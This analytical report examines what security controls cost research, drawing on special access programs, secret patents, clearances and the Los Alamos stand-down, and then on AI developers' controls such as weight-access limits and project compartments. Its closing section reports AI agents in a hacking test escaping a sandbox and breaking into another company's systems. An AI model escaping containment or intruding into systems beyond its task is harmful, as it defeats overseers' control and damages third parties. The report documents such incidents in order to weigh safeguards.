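Suppose a program spends $97 million on everything except security. If security takes 3 percent of the total, the program costs $100 million. At 10 percent it costs about $108 million, and at 40 percent about $162 million. The commission considered its ranges verifiable but reported the 40 percent figure as one manager's estimate, so that figure shouldn't be taken as typical of special access programs.

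These shares cover visible spending. In surveys of contractors that independent auditors later validated, 60 to 80 percent of the costs billed to security was pay for guards, couriers, document controllers and security managers. The surveys were voluntary and could not capture the hours engineers spent filling in clearance forms or escorting visitors. The Joint Security Commission concluded that "no one has a good handle on what security really costs".

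The commission thought the hidden costs might be very large. In one of its examples, a West Coast defense firm regularly had to send staff to a sensitive site near Boston. The program's security plan forbade any visible connection between the firm and the site, so travelers had to change planes in an intermediate city. An accountant would record the extra fare as travel but might never record the lost hours.

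One government organization estimated that a system to track its contractors' security spending would cost about $12 million to set up and $8 million a year to run. The commission preferred to track labor and facilities, which made up about 90 percent of billed security costs, and to sample a few large firms for the rest. That approach would make the bills more accurate but still miss most of the lost research time.

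National totals have the same limitation. The Los Angeles Times' *Cold War End Doesn't Ease Secrecy Trend* (1994) reported that the government might be spending more than $16 billion a year to protect secrets, with defense contractors accounting for an estimated $13.8 billion. The estimate covers all national security secrets, not special access programs alone, and does not measure how much faster the work would have gone without the controls.

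Compartments can also keep out the people who are supposed to notice waste. Representative Patricia Schroeder, who chaired the House subcommittee on military research and technology in 1994, complained that she was not cleared for every special access program, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *Protecting Government Against the Public*. A duplicated project can survive for a long time if the two teams don't know about each other and the legislators who fund them don't know about the duplication.

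### What happened to inventions the government made secret

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) measured the effects of secrecy across thousands of inventions. In July 1940, Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep an application secret if its disclosure might harm public safety or defense. Reviewers from four agencies examined the applications, and one recommendation was enough for an order. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 disclosure could bring two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. At the end of November 1945, it lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

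This sudden end let Gross compare patents by length of secrecy, since an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Reviewers had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret, which would have biased a simple comparison with public patents. Gross therefore compared each secret patent with others filed in the same year and technical class, then checked whether the gap between them changed with the length of secrecy. He also used patents that officials had reviewed but left public as a comparison group. He excluded patents from the Manhattan Project, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

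Gross measured follow-on work by counting how often later patents cited each invention. He found no clear effect of longer secrecy across all secret patents, but the results differed between firms with and without government contracts for wartime research. Among firms without contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely, relative to comparable public patents, to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. The contractors' patents showed no detectable loss from longer secrecy.

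Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the gap then faded. Gross interprets this as the loss of one round of follow-on inventions before other inventors returned to the ideas. Patents did not list citations until 1947, so he also traced new technical words through later patent titles and found similar results.

Firms that received many secrecy orders in a technical field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without wartime contracts reacted most. Some firms may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks it more likely that they cut research in those fields, because larger firms would probably have reacted more if companies were only switching to trade secrets.

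Products disappeared from the market as well. Gross searched five editions of the chemical company Du Pont's catalog for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had not reviewed appeared, but almost none from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference was gone. The secrecy also seems to have worked, since words from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945.

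The contrast between contractors and other firms suggests that permitted sharing could reduce the loss. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which let others build on it. This fits Oppenheimer's policy of wide discussion among people who already had access. But contractors also had the government as a customer, which gave them a reason to continue in the same field. The study can't fully separate the two explanations.

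Secrecy orders also differ from compartments inside a laboratory. The orders kept inventions from rivals and the public, and removed the chance to earn money from a patent. Employees in a compartment still receive a salary, so the effect of losing patent income doesn't apply to them. The delay in follow-on work is more relevant to compartments, because it depends on who can learn of an idea.

### Waiting for a clearance

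Researchers need a clearance before they can enter a compartment, and the work may have to wait for it. The applicant completes a long personal history, which investigators then check. In 2004 Congress set a goal of deciding 90 percent of cases within an average of 60 days, but Top Secret cases have regularly taken several times as long.

The steady-state loss depends on turnover as well as the wait. In an illustrative laboratory that replaces 10 percent of its staff each year, with every recruit waiting eight months, about 6.7 percent of the staff lack access at any given time. The loss is smaller if recruits can do useful unclassified work in the meantime. It is larger if the laboratory must grow quickly. With the same wait, a laboratory that hires half its staff in one year could lose a third of a year's work on the secret project. A delay that seems tolerable in a stable organization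 can therefore badly hurt a new program.

A clearance from one agency doesn't always satisfy another. In a case from the Joint Security Commission, a contractor needed to move 170 employees to work for the Defense Intelligence Agency. All of them already had clearances on record in a shared database, but the agency asked each for a new personal history and decided again whether to clear them. After six months it had processed 32 people. At that rate, processing all 170 would have taken almost 32 months.

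The Joint Security Commission chose the case to illustrate waste, so it was probably worse than usual. The commission judged that the security system as a whole had reached "unacceptable levels of inefficiency, inequity, and cost". It recommended that agencies accept each other's decisions, which would save time without lowering the standard for the original investigation.

When a project's classification rises, its existing staff may have to wait for new clearances. Defense Tech's *All That Secrecy Is Expensive* (2004) quoted a complaint that classification levels on some programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had risen as fast as staff could upgrade their clearances, or faster. The complaint includes no count of the people affected. If it was accurate, researchers who understood a project well could have lost access to their own work while they waited for approval.

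### Work that can't leave the room

People who handle the most sensitive intelligence must usually work in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a government-approved room or building with controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping. Staff leave their phones outside and can't take the work home. A researcher who has an idea in the evening often can't write it down in useful detail and has to remember it until morning.

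The time lost depends heavily on how often people enter and leave the secure area. If each round trip takes eight minutes, including walking, storing a phone and logging in again, four trips a day take 32 minutes, or nearly 7 percent of an eight-hour day. Someone who stays inside all day loses much less time but has less contact with colleagues outside. The number of desks can matter more than the time it takes to enter. A team with 30 cleared people and 20 secure desks has to leave a third of them outside at any time.

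RAND has studied how intelligence agencies could let staff do unclassified tasks at sites outside these rooms. That would free secure desks for work that needs them and give analysts easier access to the internet and outside experts. It would also let recruits start useful work before their clearances arrive. Separating the tasks cleanly is difficult because even if every article an analyst reads is public, a list of all those on one subject could reveal what the agency wants to know.

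## Crackdowns and shutdowns at Los Alamos

Between 1999 and 2005, Los Alamos went through two security scandals, a crackdown on its staff and a shutdown that halted some work for as long as ten months. The evidence on the crackdown comes almost entirely from interviews. The 2004 shutdown is better documented, with restart dates for hundreds of activities, but the two official estimates of its cost differ by a factor of three. Most of these losses came from the transition, so they are a poor guide to the losses the same rules would cause once established.

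### The Wen Ho Lee case and the missing hard drives

In 1999 the public learned that the government suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of passing classified information to China (Los Angeles Times, 1999). Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count and went free. The judge said federal authorities had "embarrassed the nation", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat*. Lee admitted copying nuclear data from the secure computer system onto portable tapes, and several were still missing. The laboratory therefore had a real security problem, even though most of the case against him collapsed.

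The Energy Department tightened security while the case was still open. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson appointed a "security czar" and required key laboratory staff to take polygraph tests. Officials also began inspecting staff email. Their software didn't check attachments, so they added manual reviews, according to Route Fifty's *Energy confronts the human side of security issue* (2000).

A second scandal followed in May 2000, when two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, went missing. They belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), a group trained to disable nuclear devices at short notice. The drives held information that could help an enemy design a nuclear weapon. Richardson asked two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, to find out what had gone wrong.

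According to *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), staff noticed on May 7 that the drives were gone. The rules required them to report the loss within eight hours, but senior managers did not learn of it until June 1. On June 16 both drives turned up behind a photocopier, inside the secure area but outside their vault. Investigators had already searched that area twice. Nobody could establish where the drives had been, and the FBI opened an investigation. Richardson ordered further measures, including tighter control of vaults and encryption of some storage media.

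### What Baker and Hamilton heard

Baker and Hamilton read the department's security rules, interviewed dozens of people inside and outside it, sent out a questionnaire and visited Los Alamos and Sandia. In August they held two roundtables at Los Alamos with members of NEST and of X Division, which designs nuclear weapons. They promised not to name the speakers. They didn't interview anyone the FBI thought might have been involved in the loss.

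They concluded that the Lee case, a recent fire and the search for the drives had together "devastated morale and productivity", which they considered the most worrisome known consequence of the incident. FBI agents had put crime-scene tape across the workspace, and prosecutors had questioned employees before a grand jury. Some employees had taken out second mortgages to pay their lawyers. One NEST member was close to quitting the team because colleagues could not get into their own offices.

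Baker and Hamilton also found that security rules changed often, sometimes within a single part of the laboratory, and that managers didn't consult the people affected. As a result, some employees couldn't run programs they needed for their work, because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks and a rule presumably barred them from leaving a machine running unattended.

A rule like that has no effect on a program that finishes in an hour, but it can make a six-hour program impossible to run. In the earlier formula, *k* becomes infinite for that part of the work, and any project that depends on it stops. A scientist could get around the rule if a colleague could take over at the machine or the program could save its progress and resume later. Someone who used the programs could have pointed out the problem before the rule took effect, which is a good reason to consult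 staff about new rules.

The review doesn't measure how much output fell. Baker and Hamilton visited during a criminal investigation and a few months after a wildfire had disrupted the laboratory, so they couldn't separate the effect of the new rules from the effects of the fire and the investigation. Frightened and angry employees may also have exaggerated. The review is strong evidence that morale was low and that particular rules stopped work, but its claim about productivity is a judgment based on what people said.

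### Applicants, refusals and departures

Jim Danneskiold, a laboratory spokesman, told The Christian Science Monitor that neither the number nor the quality of applicants had dropped overall. But more people were turning down jobs, and very few Asian or Asian American candidates were still accepting the most prestigious positions. Lee was of Taiwanese descent, so some of them may have feared coming under suspicion too.

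A laboratory can lose recruits even when the number of applicants holds steady. Suppose it receives 200 applications a year and offers jobs to the best 20 people. If 15 accept one year and only 10 the next, it loses a third of its recruits. It can fill the empty posts with people lower on its list, but then the quality of its recruits falls even though its applicants are as good as before. The refusals at Los Alamos fit what its Fellows had reported a year earlier, that top candidates for a fellowship had declined because of the restrictions on foreigners.

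The departures of existing staff are harder to explain. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that Los Alamos had lost half its computing scientists in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. Danneskiold also described an exodus from the main computer science group but attributed it to better pay in the private sector. Technology companies were hiring heavily at the time, so some of these people would probably have left anyway. To separate the two causes, the laboratory could have compared its departures with those from university computing departments, which faced the same competition for staff but had no crackdown.

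### Twenty-five years of ignored warnings

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB, 1999) made the case for a crackdown before the hard drives disappeared. President Clinton asked it in March 1999 to review security at the weapons laboratories, and a panel of board members spent 90 days reviewing documents and conducting interviews. The panel praised the science but said the Energy Department had "the worst security record on secrecy" its members had ever encountered. Official inquiries had found the same weaknesses for more than 25 years, and the department had repeatedly failed to fix them.

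According to PFIAB, officials at the department and the laboratories defeated reforms by waiting for their sponsors to leave. The department had nine secretaries in 22 years. A task force set up by Energy Secretary James Watkins criticized its security in 1990, but the resulting initiatives faded after the administration changed two years later. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list of reforms in 1996, and officials dropped it after he left. In 1998 they even tried to delay a presidential directive on security. Meanwhile, the laboratories had become more exposed, as PFIAB noted that foreign visitors to key weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 a year in the late 1980s to 5,900 in the mid-1990s.

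This history is a reason to be careful with complaints about morale. If officials withdraw every rule that staff dislike, staff learn that they can defeat rules by complaining. The loss of the hard drives, less than a year after the panel's report, also suggests that the panel's warning was justified. Baker and Hamilton found confusion about who was responsible for NEST's security. Some employees argued that the three-week delay in reporting the loss broke no rule, because the drives weren't "missing" until staff had checked whether another laboratory had them. Managers rejected this argument.

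The panel was more cautious about the damage to national security, which it said was unknown and might be unknowable. It added that politicians on both sides had exaggerated. It also valued the laboratories' foreign scientists and considered some almost irreplaceable. Its findings are consistent with those of Baker and Hamilton, since a laboratory can have weak security and still lose output to a clumsy attempt to strengthen it. Baker and Hamilton also wanted stronger security, but they thought fear of prosecution was making it worse.

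### Guarding a few "islands" well

In October 2000 Richardson authorized a 19-member Commission on Science and Security, led by John Hamre, to study how the department could protect secrets without weakening its science. The commission found no scientist who thought protecting national security information was unimportant and no security official who thought scientists could do without outside colleagues. The two groups disagreed about which information carried serious risks and how to protect it, and the commission judged that their ability to work together had been badly damaged.

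Hamre set out the commission's answer in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He compared the department's sensitive work to a few "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified science. After the scandals, the department had imposed many of its new measures everywhere, including at laboratories with very different security needs from Los Alamos. Hamre wanted it to protect the sensitive work well and stop trying to guard everything.

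This could improve both security and output. In a hypothetical laboratory, 100 of the 1,000 researchers handle important secrets. If a rule takes 5 percent of everyone's time, the laboratory loses the equivalent of 50 researchers. If a stricter rule takes 20 percent of the time of only those 100 people, the secrets are better protected and the laboratory loses the equivalent of 20 researchers.

The department couldn't make this comparison. According to the Commission on Science and Security, it had no system for ranking its secrets by risk, and it ignored the harm to science when it decided how much to spend on security. The commission recommended comparing the added value of each security measure with that of other measures and of research. It wanted each laboratory's director to be responsible for both science and security. It also recommended using polygraphs mainly in investigations and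 dropping the label "sensitive unclassified", which had no usable definition.

The hard drives show how difficult it can be to draw the boundaries. Baker and Hamilton thought that each document on them was probably classified correctly, but that putting all the documents on one small drive made its loss far more dangerous. A better vault could not protect the drives all the time, because NEST had to carry them to exercises and emergencies. Baker and Hamilton suggested encrypting such collections and using secure communications in the field instead of carrying drives.

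Los Alamos reduced the number of items it had to guard. In late 2003 it had more than 80,000 classified disks, drives and other removable media, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The laboratory moved much of the data to secure networks and destroyed the originals, which left about 35,000 items. During the 2004 stand-down it cut the number to 20,000 and kept them in 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them daily. It planned to get below 5,000.

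Having fewer items greatly reduces the work of checking them. Assuming each check takes one minute, checking 80,000 items a day takes about 167 people working full time, while 20,000 items take about 42 people and 5,000 take about 10. Central libraries also moved this work from researchers to specialists, though researchers then had to go to a library to use a disk.

### The 2004 stand-down

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees had broken the rules in both cases and tried to cover it up. On July 16, the director, Peter Nanos, halted all work except activities that managers designated as critical. He also pointed to a longer decline. The laboratory had recorded 98 safety, security and environmental incidents in the previous 12 months,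 up from 81 in fiscal 2002.

Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities at three levels of risk. They did this together with the local office of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories. GAO reported when each group received permission to restart:

| Risk | Activities | Examples | Share allowed to resume normal work |
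|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | 75 percent by July 31, 2004; all by August 18 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial tasks | 83 percent by October 25, 2004; all by December 16 |
| High | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified removable media | 21 percent by October 25, 2004; 47 percent by December 16; 78 percent by February 3, 2005 |

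The stand-down officially ended on May 27, 2005. Explosive tests that had continued under special oversight were among the last activities to return to normal.

Low-risk work could restart after each employee had met with a supervisor, completed the required reading and training, and committed to following the rules. For the other work, teams had to assess their own activities and fix urgent problems. A review board then checked the results, and both Nanos and the NNSA site manager had to approve the restart. High-risk activities also required an independent review of their facilities. The Deputy Secretary of Energy had to approve any work with classified removable media.

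Research recovered more slowly than the count of resumed activities suggests. Almost nine in ten activities could run again by August 18, but that total included administration. Scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September, and most high-risk work had still not restarted in late October. Much of the nuclear weapons program depended on that work.

Exceptions to the shutdown prevented some of the most expensive delays. The laboratory shipped a nuclear fuel test assembly to France on schedule. Officials said this avoided a delay of several years and $1 billion in extra costs. An employee stayed in Greece to finish calibrating radiation detectors for the Athens Olympics. Managers could grant such exceptions quickly when they knew which deadlines mattered.

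### Why the cost estimates differ

Los Alamos estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million, while NNSA put the cost at no more than $370 million. The laboratory's operating costs were about $2 billion in fiscal 2004, so the estimates equal about 6 percent and 18 percent of a year's spending.

GAO explained much of the difference with a hypothetical unit that pays $10,000 a day for labor. Its staff spend 40 percent of their time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work. The laboratory counted only the share of work that was still halted. NNSA counted the whole unit until all its work had resumed:

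| Stage | Daily cost, Los Alamos method | Daily cost, NNSA method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has resumed | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work has resumed | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and moderate-risk work has resumed | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Everything has resumed | $0 | $0 |

The gap between the two estimates grows with time. Suppose low-risk work in this unit resumes after 20 working days, moderate-risk work after another 60 and high-risk work after 60 more. The laboratory's method gives $200,000 + $360,000 + $60,000, or $620,000. NNSA's method gives 140 days at $10,000 each, or $1.4 million. NNSA counts all of the unit's pay as a loss for the last 60 days, even though nine tenths of its work has resumed. NNSA officials acknowledged that this overstated the cost, but they used the method because they could not verify which employees worked on which activities.

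Support costs also account for about $34 million of the $249 million gap. Los Alamos counted the cost of administrative and other support work only while that work itself was halted. When a human resources office reopened, the laboratory stopped counting its cost, even if the office was still serving research teams that could not work. GAO calculated that including such costs would have raised the laboratory's figure to about $155 million. Most of the remaining gap comes from NNSA's decision to count each unit as fully halted or fully running.

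Neither estimate included the cost of fixing 3,047 less urgent safety and security problems after work resumed, or the future cost of delays. The laboratory also didn't count the time of the review board's 15 members, who spent at least four months on restarts.

Both estimates start from what the laboratory spent, so neither measures lost research directly. Scientists who couldn't enter their laboratories wrote papers, planned future work and cleared a backlog of low-risk tasks. Some of their pay therefore bought useful work, though probably not the work their programs needed most. Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) put the cost to taxpayers at $4 million to $5 million a day, while a laboratory spokesman said the stand-down cost nothing above normal operating costs. The government would have paid most of those salaries anyway, so the loss was in what the staff would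 otherwise have produced.

Better records would have narrowed the range. Los Alamos didn't create separate codes for charging stand-down time until January 2005, when most activities had already resumed. Its chief financial officer said that more than 4,000 new codes would have been necessary at the start and that training people to use them would have delayed the restart. When NNSA asked for corrected timesheets going back to October, the laboratory replied that this would take more than 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million. GAO recommended that the department's contractors set up such codes to track the cost of any future stand-down. An AI developer, or any other organization that might have to halt research, could do the same.

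A narrower halt at other Energy Department sites cost much less. On July 23 the Deputy Secretary of Energy ordered them to stop work with the most sensitive classified removable media until they had completed an inventory. Almost all of them resumed within six weeks. The sites reported total costs of $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore and $2.6 million at Sandia. The comparison is rough, because the sites used different accounting methods and didn't have to deal with Los Alamos's safety problems, but it suggests that halting only the activity in question is far cheaper than stopping a whole laboratory.

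### What the programs lost and recovered

Managers at Los Alamos and NNSA told GAO that almost all of the affected programs had recovered by the end of September 2005. The weapons program had changed only one major delivery date. Defense Department officials, who depended on the results, broadly agreed.

"Recovered" here mostly means that programs still expected to meet their deadlines. To do so, they dropped less important tests and some design options, and left less time to analyze results. The team making plutonium cores for the W88 warhead planned to fit 12 months of production into 10. Simulation staff regularly worked overtime. If a later test had revealed a fault, the teams would have had little time to fix it. The tests completed by late 2005 had mostly matched predictions, but the programs had used up much of their margin for error.

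Some losses were easier to see:

- The final design review for a refurbished W76 warhead took place three months late.
- Los Alamos couldn't supply a key component to Sandia, which as a result built 300 fewer neutron generators than planned. Each was worth about $75,000, or $22.5 million in total.
- A project to dispose of surplus weapons material lost $14 million, and a demonstration of its equipment slipped by as much as 18 months.
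- The Air Force could not talk to Los Alamos engineers about a recalled part in satellite sensors, which contributed to a four-month delay.
- Visiting researchers, some from foreign universities, flew home from the laboratory's magnet facility. Users lost at least 135 days of magnet time.

People outside Los Alamos suffered much of this damage, and the laboratory's cost estimate did not fully include it. A halt at a shared facility can delay many organizations that had nothing to do with the incident.

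The stand-down also had benefits. The laboratory's teams found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, including 430 that they had to fix before restarting. The simulation program finished an important software review. NNSA's site manager considered the length of the halt reasonable. Brad Lee Holian, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, told Physics Today that a day each on safety and security would have been useful but that a two-month shutdown made no sense. The site manager had earlier discussed a series of smaller halts at individual facilities, but he and the laboratory had not agreed on a plan. Smaller halts might have found many of the same problems at a lower cost.

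### The disks that never existed

Energy Department investigators concluded that the two missing disks had never existed and that employees had only recorded bar codes for them. The FBI agreed, according to the Associated Press report *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). GAO added that the employees responsible had later falsified inventory records to hide the mistake. The Energy Department still called the security weaknesses severe, and NNSA cut the University of California's fee for managing the laboratory from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million.

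Earlier, in March 2004, the laboratory had found that someone had destroyed a classified disk without the proper paperwork. Staff reported the problem to the right officials, and the laboratory kept working. If the employees with the unused bar codes had also reported their mistake, the laboratory might have corrected its records without a search. It might still have stopped work later, because Nanos was also responding to the laser accident and other safety incidents.

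Fear is one plausible reason to hide a small mistake. After the Lee case, employees knew that a security error could lead to prison as well as a reprimand. Baker and Hamilton warned that people would stop volunteering information under those conditions, and they recommended ending the Energy Department's "zero tolerance" policy so that staff could report errors without undue fear. One employee told them that a few years earlier, a department office had encouraged staff to report more violations. The employee said that reports shot up and officials then "started coming after us".

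Punishment can also make the statistics misleading. Suppose a laboratory has 100 security errors a year and staff report half of them. If managers encourage reporting and the share rises to 80 percent, the official count rises from 50 to 80 even though security is no worse. If managers then punish the people who reported, the count might fall to 30, and the crackdown would appear to have worked. The laboratory would still have 100 errors a year, but managers would hear about fewer of them and have fewer chances to fix small problems early.

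The increase at Los Alamos from 81 incidents to 98 could therefore reflect worse behavior, more honest reporting or both. Holian and a colleague compared safety records and concluded that Los Alamos had performed better than similar laboratories since 2000. Independent inspections would be a better test, because they don't rely on staff to report themselves.

Fear can also reduce output even when nobody has ordered work to stop. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that the safest way to work was "not to do any work at all". A scientist who expects punishment for any mistake has a reason to avoid experiments involving classified disks or complicated procedures. Frequent rule changes increase this risk because people may break a new rule without knowing it.

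Members of Congress from both parties gave a different explanation at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). They said the laboratory had long ignored rules it found inconvenient. The department's inspector general had examined the records of 305 people who left the laboratory and found that it had not followed its exit procedures for 40 percent of them, so there was no assurance that they had all returned their badges and classified documents. Members also said that managers had retaliated against employees who reported problems, which, if true, gave people reasons to keep quiet long before the stand-down.

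Many scientists blamed Nanos. Physics Today reported that Los Alamos fired four people and punished eight others over the laser accident and the supposed loss of the disks. Staff started a blog to criticize him, and in February 2005 they petitioned for his removal. One blog contributor disagreed, writing that Nanos was "our punishment" and not the problem.

The months of meetings and training did not fix reporting. In June 2005, soon after the stand-down ended, two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids. GAO found that one of them went to the hospital but did not tell managers for seven weeks. The employee's reasons are unknown, so the case could support either explanation.

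Fear and disregard for rules need different remedies. People who hide honest mistakes because they fear prison may come forward if managers treat prompt reports leniently. One employee suggested offering an amnesty, with a reasonable administrative penalty, to anyone who told the truth about the hard drives. People who think the rules don't apply to them may need stricter enforcement. A laboratory could combine the two approaches by treating quickly reported errors mildly, punishing cover-ups severely and using surprise inventories to find problems that staff don't report.

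## What AI developers already enforce

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their AI training after their models had broken into other organizations' computers. Both companies had already adopted controls similar to those at weapons laboratories and trading firms, such as restricted projects, program allowlists and limits on outbound data.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements, in which they explain what a control is for but seldom how it affects research. Outsiders know about OpenAI's compartments through press reports that quote unnamed people.

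### Anthropic's controls on model weights

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced a stricter security standard called ASL-3 in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed this much protection but applied the standard early. The company uses more than 100 controls to keep thieves from taking model weights.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights. This slows the theft of such large files and gives security staff time to notice and block unusual traffic. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them considerably over time. Setting them had already been useful because engineers first had to find out what data normally left the company's systems.

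The limit is practical only if researchers send out far less data than a thief would. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the company lets 100 gigabytes leave each day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 days. If 500 researchers shared it, each could send out 200 megabytes a day, which is plenty for code and charts, so most would notice the limit only when they tried to move a large file such as a dataset.

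Anthropic also requires two people to authorize access to the weights. An employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still needs the second person's approval.

The delay depends on how quickly that person answers. A researcher who makes two requests a week and waits 15 minutes for each loses about 1 percent of a 40-hour week. A request made at midnight might hold up an experiment until morning. Anthropic could reduce the number of requests by letting researchers run experiments through software that uses the weights but doesn't let anyone copy them.

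Changes to the most sensitive code also receive more scrutiny. Some need additional reviewers, programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, and specific teams are responsible for critical parts of the code. Claude helps review routine changes. Anthropic wrote that these measures work "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", but it gave no measurements, and the claim covers only code review, not the other ASL-3 controls.

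In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles. Their share of the company's operating costs was probably smaller, because AI developers spend heavily on computers as well as staff. If pay made up a quarter of a developer's operating costs and security staff earned the average salary, the pay of 5.2 percent of the staff would account for 1.3 percent of the costs. For comparison, the Joint Security Commission estimated in 1994 that direct security spending took 1 to 3 percent of operating costs in acknowledged classified programs.

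### What a researcher would notice

In August 2026, Anthropic gave an updated list of ten controls in a report on the risks of its models. The list appears in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. Anthropic also announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The table shows how some of these controls would probably affect a researcher, judging from how each one works.

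| Control | Probable effect on a researcher |
|---|---|
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | Large files stay inside the secure environment |
| Two-person approval | Access to weights waits for a colleague |
| Program allowlist | A new program doesn't run until someone approves it |
| Device authorization | Personal laptops can't connect |
| Hourly identity checks for privileged cloud accounts | Up to eight more logins in a working day |
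| Location rules for privileged operations | Some tasks fail from a hotel or another unapproved network |
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | A program can't download a missing package while it runs |

The hourly checks could be tiresome for people with privileged cloud accounts, the only people who would face them. Eight more logins a day would add about a third to the average of 23 that NIST employees recorded in their diaries. A researcher who rarely needs such an account would hardly notice the checks.

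The default block on outbound traffic affects anyone whose programs fetch software or data from the internet. Researchers at the weapons laboratories have the same problem. They keep a store of approved packages inside the network, which should work here too. Fortune (2026) described the change as cutting off "most" outbound internet traffic, which fits a default block with exceptions. How much the block slows research depends heavily on how long an exception takes to approve.

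Exceptions also make it harder to judge how strict the controls are. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps. Researchers with exceptions avoid the delays a control causes, so the company could report that the control caused little trouble because the people it would affect most were exempt. Productivity may fall later, as the company closes the exceptions.

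### Project "tents" at OpenAI

OpenAI restricts who may discuss some of its projects, a practice it calls "tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report from July 2025, which relied on several unnamed people close to the company. Employees can see a project's code and data, or talk about the project, only after the company has admitted them to it. According to The Decoder, staff developing o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had to check that a colleague had also been admitted to the project before discussing it.

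Other measures in the report include fingerprint scans to enter sensitive laboratories and tighter vetting of staff. OpenAI air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. A researcher using such a system would need permission for a routine download.

The tents reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said OpenAI had since given more people access to only the things they needed.

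Those two remarks describe compartments that were too large. Suppose a secret project has ten parts and needs a specialist's help with one. If all ten parts share a compartment, managers must either reveal nine parts the specialist doesn't need or do without the help. If each part has its own compartment, they can reveal only the relevant one, though somebody then has to keep ten lists of names instead of one. If OpenAI made this change widely, the slowdown people remember from the early months was partly temporary, caused by the transition. We can't tell from one person's account how much of it remains.

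OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that it moved faster after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained its model on answers from OpenAI's models, a method called distillation. Tents do little against distillation, because anyone who can use the product can collect its answers. The case for tents is that they protect unpublished methods, such as the way OpenAI trained o1.

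OpenAI's own public statements are more general. Its security page lists encryption, change management and strict access controls. In a document for governments, OpenAI adds hardware-backed protection and a "zero-trust architecture", in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the company's network. These statements support the reports that OpenAI limits access, but they don't include how long researchers wait for it.

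### DeepSeek's travel limits

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative trading firm, so its managers came from an industry used to guarding research. Press reports in March 2025 said that DeepSeek had restricted foreign travel for some employees. Such restrictions make it harder for a rival or a foreign government to approach staff, but they don't stop anyone from sending a file over the internet.

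Restrictions on foreign travel take up little working time. A researcher who would otherwise spend two weeks a year at foreign conferences gains ten working days. The losses come from missed conversations, fewer joint projects and recruits who refuse to work under such terms, and they would take longer to appear.

DeepSeek's release record is weak evidence of how the limits affected its research. The January 2025 model came out before the press reports, so it is relevant only if the limits were already in force. DeepSeek released more models later that year, which suggests that the limits were bearable, but it might have released better ones without them. Its supply of advanced chips also affects how quickly it can develop models. A useful comparison would need the dates of the limits, the number of people they covered, and the numbers of departures and refused job offers before and after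 they took effect.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted work in 2026 because of what AI agents did, not because of employee theft. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a long task, often by writing and running its own code. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

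OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then examined each workload separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

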